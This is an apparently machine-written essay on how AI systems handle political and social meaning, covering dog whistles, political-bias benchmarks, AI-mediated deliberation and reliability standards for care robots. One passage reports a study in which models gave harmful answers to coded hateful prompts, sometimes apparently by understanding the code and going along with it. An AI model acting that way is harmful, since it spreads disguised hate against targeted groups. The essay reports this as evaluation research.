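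The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model picks the sentence most likely to lead her listener to the truth, whereas a political candidate picks the one most likely to win support. Suppose 50 of the home's 100 residents want lunch at twelve and 50 want it at one, and each will vote for a candidate who seems to agree with them. If the candidate names a time, she can expect 50 votes. If she promises "a lunchtime that suits people", and each resident has a 70% chance of thinking she means their preferred time, she can expect 70.

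A robot that asked her "Do you mean twelve or one?" would be asking her to give up 20 votes, so it would probably get another vague answer. The clarifying questions that worked for blue cloths depend on a speaker who wants to be clear. Vagueness can also be honest, as when it lets opponents sign the same agreement and leave the hardest point for later.

### Coded language

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most listeners but carries a specific second meaning for a particular audience. It differs from strategic ambiguity, which lets each group hear what it hopes to hear. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, by Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, explains that people use dog whistles on social media to get past hate-speech filters and keep plausible deniability.

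*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) gives "cosmopolitan" as an example of a dogwhistle, since it means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to a few. The far right uses it today, and the Soviet press attacked "rootless cosmopolitans" in Stalin's campaign against Jewish intellectuals. A dogwhistle's second meaning needn't be hateful. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in 2003, many evangelical Christians recognised a hymn, and other listeners heard ordinary rhetoric.

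Software is poor at discovering new codes. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) reports that three leading methods had F-scores below 5% on social media posts. A new method using language models gained 2 to 20 points, which still leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, tested how models respond to known coded terms. They wrote 50 prompt templates, such as a question about how the model would join an online discussion of some topic, and filled each with either a coded term or an openly offensive one. Ten models gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the coded prompts and 3.8% of the offensive ones. Requests for humour had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 21.5% for coded terms.

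The fourfold gap is hard to interpret because the researchers scored the two sets differently. An answer to a coded prompt counted as harmful if it looked innocent but was harmful when read in code, and most failures were of this kind. The scoring for offensive prompts had no such category. A model could fail by missing the code and writing something friendly about the term, or by understanding the code and going along with it. Liu and colleagues suspect the second in larger models, which did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family, but the scores can't be used to tell which happened.

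A list of coded phrases reflects political judgments. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) lists "secure the border" and "abolish birthright citizenship" as dog whistles. Some people surely use these phrases to signal hostility to immigrants, but many voters support these policies and say so openly, and they would object if a robot interpreted the phrases as slurs. A list compiled by conservatives might well include "equity", which some of them hear as code for racial quotas. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that labelling gets harder when annotators must distinguish hostility toward a group from criticism of a policy, and cites evidence that party cues affect how models label political text.

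### When a politician contradicts herself

A councillor might tell tenants in March that she supports a rent cap, then tell landlords in June that she opposes one. The contradiction has at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Slip | One odd statement, soon corrected, with no effect on her votes |
| Change of mind | One position before a certain date and another after it, whoever is listening |
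| Message to two audiences | A position that varies with the audience, whatever the date |
| Compromise | The same stated preference throughout, but a vote against it in exchange for something |

Her two statements alone are equally consistent with a change of mind and with a message to two audiences. What she tells the next group of tenants would help show which explanation is right. A model therefore needs information about when she spoke, to whom, and how she voted, but a plain transcript may contain none of it.

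Real political cases can be hard to interpret. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" in 1988 and accepted tax rises in 1990 as part of a budget deal with a Democratic Congress. This was fairly clearly a compromise, though his critics called it a broken promise. Barack Obama opposed same-sex marriage in his 2008 campaign and endorsed it in 2012, saying that his views had evolved. His adviser David Axelrod later wrote that Obama had privately supported it all along, which Obama disputed. A model with only the public speeches would have classified this as a change of mind, possibly wrongly.

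### Labelling political texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Each task had 100 texts and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. Thirteen models and the three researchers followed the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

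On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged an alpha of 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people's alpha was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. People agreed no better than chance on whether a text used emotive rhetoric. Models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that people disagreed about.

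Recent models label political texts about as consistently as careful people. But these people had no training or practice on the tasks, and a trained team would probably agree more. High agreement also can't reveal a bias that people and models share.

Clearer instructions raised human agreement on one task from about 0.27 to 0.64. That is a real improvement when coders are deciding whether a speech mentions an adversary's domestic politics, but clearer instructions wouldn't help much with a contested concept. If they define "fair" as first come, first served, every coder will agree that the rota is unfair, but only because whoever wrote the instructions decided what "fair" means.

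*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political alignment even from conversations that weren't explicitly political, with more confidence when the subject was a politicised name such as Tesla or Taylor Swift. A care robot that can do this might infer how a resident votes even if she has never told anyone. It might then misinterpret an ordinary complaint, such as one about her food, as a political statement.

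### Measuring political bias

An older way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire such as the Political Compass, which places people on a left–right scale and an authoritarian–libertarian one. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of 24 models. Most of the conversational ones gave left-of-centre answers, but users could steer them anywhere on the spectrum. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that most leaned libertarian-left on average. But the language, instructions and answer format all shifted the results considerably, so a single questionnaire score means little.

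In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) have models vote on motions that real parliaments have decided, then compare the models' votes with those of the parties. The comparison shows which parties a model votes like, but no party, even one in the centre, is a neutral standard.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps opposing political sides equally well. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing positions. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

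A model could pass this test by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic therefore also counted how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. The best model, Opus 4.1, did so only 46% of the time. This may not be a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay usually wants one side argued.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions per topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Answers to angry liberal questions were less neutral than answers to angry conservative ones.

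Each company wrote its own definition of bias and graded the answers with one of its own models. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models may be more consistent than people, or they may miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one difference between them: GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

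Both tests mainly cover American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model exceeded 2.8%. A test that scored only the finished answers would miss this kind of bias.

Governments are also interested in what counts as neutral. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a US executive order meant to keep "woke" AI out of government, and says it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic published its political bias test as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke" AI. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so an official test would have to impose one.

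### Dissent that nobody voices

Politics also happens in small meetings. If a manager ends a residents' meeting by asking, "So we're all happy with the new mealtimes?" and nobody speaks, a robot taking the minutes has to decide whether to record the silence as agreement.

To do that well, it would need some theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and want. *MeetingToM* tests this ability in meetings. It uses recordings from the AMI Meeting Corpus, so a model can in principle use faces and voices as well as words. MeetingToM's developers haven't released the annotations yet, so other researchers can't run the test.

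Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, study a related problem, in which people wrongly think they agree. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch", the engineer agrees, and a week later they discover that they had different software in mind. Nothing in the transcript would reveal the misunderstanding, so the researchers have a model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If two people choose different answers, they may have a hidden disagreement.

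In 18 real meetings, a small model trained to find unvoiced disagreements found an average of 2.89 per meeting that the participants confirmed. On invented dialogues with planted disagreements, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.2% when it listed the disagreements directly and 49.5% when it wrote questions, while the trained model reached 51.8%. The main obstacle was information that participants had never mentioned, which limits how much a better reading of the transcript would help.

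A resident who dislikes the new mealtimes but keeps quiet knows that she disagrees. Private questions could reveal her disagreement too, but only if she trusts the robot not to tell the manager.

To interpret the silence, the robot would need to know about the interests, history and power involved. Perhaps the earlier dinner saves the manager overtime pay, the last resident who complained lost her favourite table, and everyone in the room depends on the staff for help with washing. Suppose 60% of residents support the change, and 90% of those who oppose it would stay silent in front of the manager, as would all of its supporters. Then the chance that a silent resident supports it is

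$$\frac{0.60 \times 1}{0.60 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.90} = 0.625,$$

barely more than before the manager asked. Even with such facts, models may struggle to predict what happens next. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) reports that models which correctly inferred individuals' private motives still failed to predict how the group would behave.

The robot also needs to consider who will read the minutes. The people who kept quiet would consider "No objections" accurate, but an inspector would take it as approval. "The manager asked whether everyone was happy, and nobody replied" is harder to misread.

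Nakamura and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on a disagreement without settling it. If $Y$ out of $N$ people clearly support something and $A$ are unclear, the true share of supporters $\theta$ lies in the range

$$\frac{Y}{N} \leq \theta \leq \frac{Y + A}{N}.$$

Of the 20 residents, 9 are clearly in favour and 6 are unclear, so support is between 45% and 75%. The minutes can give that range. For the window seats, they can record the three rules that residents called fair and who argued for each.

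### The Habermas Machine and what followed

The best-known attempt to have AI help groups find common ground is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, whose results appeared in 2024. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about reaching understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

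1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts.
5. Members write criticisms, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

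The Schulze method, used to count the votes, favours a draft that would beat each of the others head to head. For example, five residents might be choosing between three drafts about the window seats. Two residents rank "first come, first served" first, a rota second and priority for the housebound third. Two rank them in the opposite order. One ranks the rota first, "first come, first served" second and priority for the housebound third. The rota beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first.

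*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight.

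A system that rewards endorsement might reward strategic ambiguity, since everyone can endorse "the seats should be shared fairly". Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer than the human mediators', which is some evidence against this, although a clearly written statement can still leave the hard part unresolved.

Participants still had to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on scale, and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. The representatives might agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models converged more than the human groups they were imitating. On a version of the task with the same structure but different content, they mostly agreed on wrong answers. Unlike most political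 questions, that task had a right answer, but a representative that drops a minority view too soon would do at least as much damage in politics.

### Understanding a dispute and having the authority to decide it

A court interpreter may understand a dispute better than anyone else in the room but has no say in the verdict. Similarly, if a robot predicted every resident's vote perfectly, the residents would still not have voted. They might change their minds during the discussion. Those who lose also have more reason to accept the result if they took part, and they can vote out a committee that ignores them.

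The current case for involving machines is mostly about scale. Tessler and colleagues start from the political scientist James Fishkin's point that elections include everyone equally but involve little deliberation, while citizens' assemblies deliberate well but have room for few people. An AI mediator could let far more people take part in something like an assembly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* adds that an assembly is demanding for the few dozen citizens who take part, and that most people never receive an invitation. Someone with two jobs or a disabling illness may otherwise have no say.

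Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that deliberating builds abilities that citizens keep only by practising. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating democracy as a problem for technology to solve, and think this makes politics less political. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the process it is named after. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, worries that democratic institutions can't yet govern such tools properly.

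The argument about practice is strong against AI representatives, which deliberate for people. It is weaker against a mediator that gets more people to write down and defend their views, and weakest for people who would otherwise not have taken part. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, because the Habermas Machine returns its statements to the participants for approval and doesn't decide anything itself.

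But someone has to choose how the system combines people's predicted approval, and an earlier version could do this in different ways. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would all rate another 6. If the scores are added up, the first statement wins by 37 to 30. If only the least satisfied person's score counts, the second wins by 6 to 1. Whether a majority's enthusiasm should outweigh one person's strong objection is a long-standing political question, and an engineer who picks a default rule decides it for everyone. The residents could choose the rule themselves if the robot showed them what each one would do.

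The residents' authority has limits too. If they voted to keep people with foreign accents out of the window seats, the robot shouldn't help enforce the result. It could refuse and report the vote to the manager or an inspector. Either can overturn the vote, and the residents can hold them to account for doing so.

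## How well is well enough

The manager of the care home has to decide whether the robot may clear trays without a nurse watching. A regulator faces a similar decision about a driverless car, which has to read the raised hands of pedestrians and police officers. Neither can hold out for a perfect machine, because people misread each other too. They could set at least four standards:

- The machine does as well as the average person.
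- It gets a case right every time, even when irrelevant details change.
- Its costly mistakes are rare, however many cheap ones it makes.
- Somebody has to answer for its mistakes.

### Matching the average person

A machine that met this standard could replace the average person without making results worse overall. But the robot would be replacing a nurse who has known the resident for two years, rather than an average person. For the car, the average driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The car could also have a good crash rate despite a serious weakness with hand signals, because few miles of driving involve them.

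An average score can also hide large differences between abilities. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% at judging which objects were near each other and people scored 71.3%, though the model and the people answered different sets of questions. On the social questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), such as why someone has stopped running after a bus, the same model scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%.

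### Equal scores and equal ability

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models and people can tell from a 20-second clip if two people already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs were strangers, and all were playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic didn't reveal which pairs knew each other. The researchers tested 26 models, and about 90 people per format, on transcripts, sound, and video with sound. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for video with sound.

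| | All pairs | Familiar pairs | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote of the human raters | 71.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| Best model (a Gemini model) | 66.7 | 41.7 | 91.7 |

The difference between Gemini and the majority vote wasn't statistically significant, but with 96 clips, only a large difference would have been. Most of the other models did little better than guessing.

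Gemini called most pairs strangers, while people used the two answers about equally. Signal detection theory separates this kind of leaning from the ability to tell the groups apart. If $H$ is the share of familiar pairs that a rater calls familiar, and $F$ is the share of strangers that the rater wrongly calls familiar, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a positive $c$ means a leaning towards "strangers". Gemini's $d'$ was 1.12 and the human majority's was 1.16, so they could tell the groups apart about equally well. But Gemini's $c$ was 0.77, compared with 0.06 for the majority. With the same $d'$ and no leaning, Gemini would have scored about 71%.

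So the model's ability was close to the crowd's, but its answers would be much less useful in some settings. If 90% of the pairs at a lunch table know each other, Gemini's rates would make it right only 47% of the time, compared with 59% for the average person. In a waiting room where 90% are strangers, Gemini would be right 87% of the time and the average person 63%. A developer who knew the setting could correct for Gemini's lean toward answering "strangers", but a robot that moved between the two settings would need to know which it was in.

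People and models also seem to have used different evidence. People did better with video than with sound alone, but the best model score was 66.7% with or without video. A noisy dining room would probably cause more errors for a robot that relied mainly on voices.

### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across a whole family and repeated attempts. They scored 100% when success in any of several attempts counted, so they could solve these problems, but not reliably.

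Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The main kinds, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

A robot that misjudges direction will also misjudge who is looking at whom, so these faults matter for social perception. But we can't use the 86% to estimate how reliably a model reads people. Kelly and colleagues kept only families built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes the exam harder for models than ordinary easy questions. On the other hand, mugs are simpler than people, and each question has a definite answer. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also says that models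 made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that social perception is much less reliable. Social understanding was the worst of four areas for 21 of the 25 models they tested. When models failed to infer what someone wanted or believed, the most common cause was missing the decisive cue (39% of failures). Letting Claude Fable 5.1 re-inspect the material with software tools raised its social score by 22 points, but it typically took 57 steps per task, which is too slow when a resident is holding out her tray. The clips had no sound, so the models lacked some of the evidence a robot would have.

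Consistency isn't enough by itself either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score it for each task as

$$C = (2p - 1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A robot that handles the same lunch correctly four times out of five scores 0.36. One that always snatches the tray scores a perfect 1. The second robot is at least easier to repair, and staff would know to keep it away from lunch.

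The car is consistent if it recognises an officer's raised palm at dusk, in rain, and when the officer is wearing mittens. Rabanser and colleagues found that models handled technical faults well, but some still had trouble when an instruction was reworded, so a developer shouldn't assume small changes are harmless.

### How errors accumulate

The robot has to perceive the resident's cues, work out what she means, identify the norm and act on it. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four succeed together

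$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

or 66% of the time. In a home that serves 90 trays a day, the robot would go wrong at some step on about 31 of them. With 99% success over the whole chain it would still go wrong about once a day.

Real errors tend to overlap. A resident whose illness has flattened her face and voice is hard to perceive, and what she means is hard to infer. When several mistakes fall on the same case, more of the other cases are free of mistakes. The chain would succeed 90% of the time if the four steps always failed together, but only 60% of the time if they never did. Shared difficulty therefore usually pushes the success rate above the 66% expected from independent errors, but it may do so by concentrating the failures on a few people. A robot that was right 90% of the time might be wrong about the same nine residents every day.

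With backups, however, shared errors make failure more likely. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each right 80% of the time. If the robot fails only when both are wrong, it would fail 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared ones. So a second model that checks the first may add much less safety than it seems to.

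In a test using the card game Hanabi, three copies of a model each had to infer which of two conventions a teammate was using. On teammates the models had evidence about, the error rate for a single copy fell from 32% for the weakest model to 11% for the strongest. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the strongest model's copies had made their errors independently, that chance would have been 0.15%, but when one copy was wrong, the other two usually were too.

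Using different models helps somewhat, but they also fail on some of the same cases. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of visual questions in all three runs. A human check isn't fully independent either. In a set of acted clips that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, three people all misjudged the emotion 2.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

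### Keeping costly mistakes rare

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight, but leaving a finished tray on the table does very little harm, while giving a resident someone else's tablets could kill her.

Beaumaster and Schrater calculate how accurate a machine must be before acting beats doing nothing. If a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses $L$, the machine should act only if its accuracy is above

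$$a^* = \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

If taking a tray wrongly does nine times as much harm as taking one rightly does good, the robot needs to be right more than 90% of the time. If that ratio, $L$, is 999, as it might be for tablets, the robot needs to be right more than 99.9% of the time. In one simulation, models that assigned workers to jobs were right about the workers only 42% to 53% of the time. In 33 of 35 cases, they still did better than leaving the workers alone, because they almost never made the more harmful kind of mistake.

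People misjudge this trade-off too. Players of the board game Diplomacy were right 91.4% of the time when judging whether a message was a lie, but would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. Their suspicion was worthwhile only if believing a lie harmed them more than six times as much as making a false accusation.

Showing that a mistake is rare takes many trials. If a machine gets through $n$ independent trials without a mistake, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about $3/n$. At 90 trays a day, the home would need about a month without a serious error to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about nine years to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. Homes could pool their records, but their norms differ, so a good record in one home is weaker evidence about another.

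American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car would need to drive well over 200 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A large fleet can drive that far, but companies keep updating the software, and it isn't obvious how much of the old record still applies after an update. Aviation standards are much stricter. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

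### Someone to answer for mistakes

A machine meets the fourth standard if a person or company has to explain the machine's mistakes, compensate the people it harms, and fix what went wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would presumably make the care home or the manufacturer answerable for the robot.

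This standard is useful because it gives someone a reason to find and fix the machine's mistakes. It doesn't directly measure how good the machine is, since a rich company could pay for a great many mistakes. It also works only if the mistakes come to light. A crash leaves a damaged car and a recording, but a pedestrian who raises her hand, sees that the car isn't stopping and jumps back may never report it. A resident with dementia may not remember by evening that the robot took her lunch, so the home would have to look for mistakes itself, for example by having a nurse review a random sample of the robot's recordings, with the residents' consent.

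How much the other standards matter depends on whether someone checks the robot before it acts. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. A robot that asks a nurse "Shall I take Mrs Hall's tray?" could be put to work much earlier than one that decides alone. A car with nobody at the wheel has no such intermediate stage.

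### Whether a machine has to understand people

All four standards judge a machine by results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave reasons to think the results would never be good enough. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies that get hungry and hurt, and because they grew up among others with the same needs. He didn't think anyone could write this background down as facts and rules. Applied to the robot, his argument is that it can't read people without understanding them, and can't understand them because it lacks a body with needs and a life shared with others who have them.

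FriendBench is evidence against the claim that reading people requires understanding them, at least for narrow tasks. Gemini has no experience of friendship, yet it told friends from strangers about as well as the human majority. A defender of Dreyfus could say that Gemini had only learned some patterns in how friends talk and would fail where those patterns changed. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument a prediction about reliability, which researchers can test.

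The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a well-known difficult case for the claim about bodies. Madeleine, a blind woman with cerebral palsy, had never used her hands to explore things and had learned mostly from books read to her, yet she spoke intelligently about the world. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with feelings and needs, and that people had cared for her all her life. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded instead that immersion in a community's language can make up for a great deal of missing bodily experience. In his experiments, colour-blind people answering written questions could usually pass as people with normal colour vision. But they too had bodies and had lived with other people, so neither case shows that language alone is enough.

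Current tests come closer to measuring whether a machine can get by without sharing people's lives. Like McDowell's argument about moral rules, Dreyfus's original argument applies mainly to programs built from explicit rules. He later accepted that neural networks avoid that problem, but argued that they would still have to find the same things relevant as people do. The evidence gives him some support, since models often miss the cue that matters, and in NormGym they learned a new group's rules less well than the best human participants. Yet scores have been rising even though the models still have no bodies. On Guo and colleagues' social questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 22.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 36.4%. The rise may not continue to the human level, but it makes the lack of a body a less convincing explanation for the gap between models and people.

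One can accept most of what Dreyfus says about understanding and still reply that norms mainly govern conduct. A robot follows the rule against taking a plate from someone who is still eating by leaving the plate, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it. Similarly, residents don't ask whether a visitor who joins the back of the queue understands what queueing means.

The reply is strong for tasks such as queueing and handling plates. It is weaker for condolences, because people expect the speaker to mean them, which reopens the dispute about whether a moral agent needs feelings. It also doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen cases, such as a resident who has fallen asleep over her pudding. People could trust a robot that lacks understanding only on the basis of its record, which can't cover every case.

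### What a machine can be right about when people disagree

Suppose ten people watch the resident push her plate away, and six say she is annoyed while four say she is tired. A model that has to choose one label can agree with at most 60% of them, the same kind of ceiling as in SocialNav-SUB. Many tests avoid the problem by discarding such clips, but a robot will still have to deal with residents whom people find hard to read. Guo and colleagues admitted a task only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and they describe their results on reading minds as agreement with annotators rather than as truth about the people shown.

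A machine can also match the consensus more closely than people match each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded images, and pairs of them gave the same grade only 58% of the time on average. An automatic grader agreed with their majority verdict better than any two of them agreed with each other. The task wasn't social, but the same could happen with faces, and Barrett and colleagues' warning against treating agreement as accuracy would apply there.

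Some judgments can be checked against a fact. In every FriendBench clip, the two people either had met before or hadn't. A few pairs fooled most of the human raters, whether the raters read, listened or watched. Scoring by majority opinion would have counted a model's correct answers about those pairs as errors.

In the case of the plate, the robot could be right about several things. It could correctly estimate that about six in ten onlookers would say "annoyed", which matters if it needs to predict how the rest of the table will react. It could be right about whether she has finished, which it can check by offering the plate again. It could also predict what she would say if a nurse she trusts asked her later. Her own answer is usually the best evidence of what she meant, though she may be too polite to say or may not know. She may also have had nothing definite in mind, in which case no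 reading of her gesture is correct.
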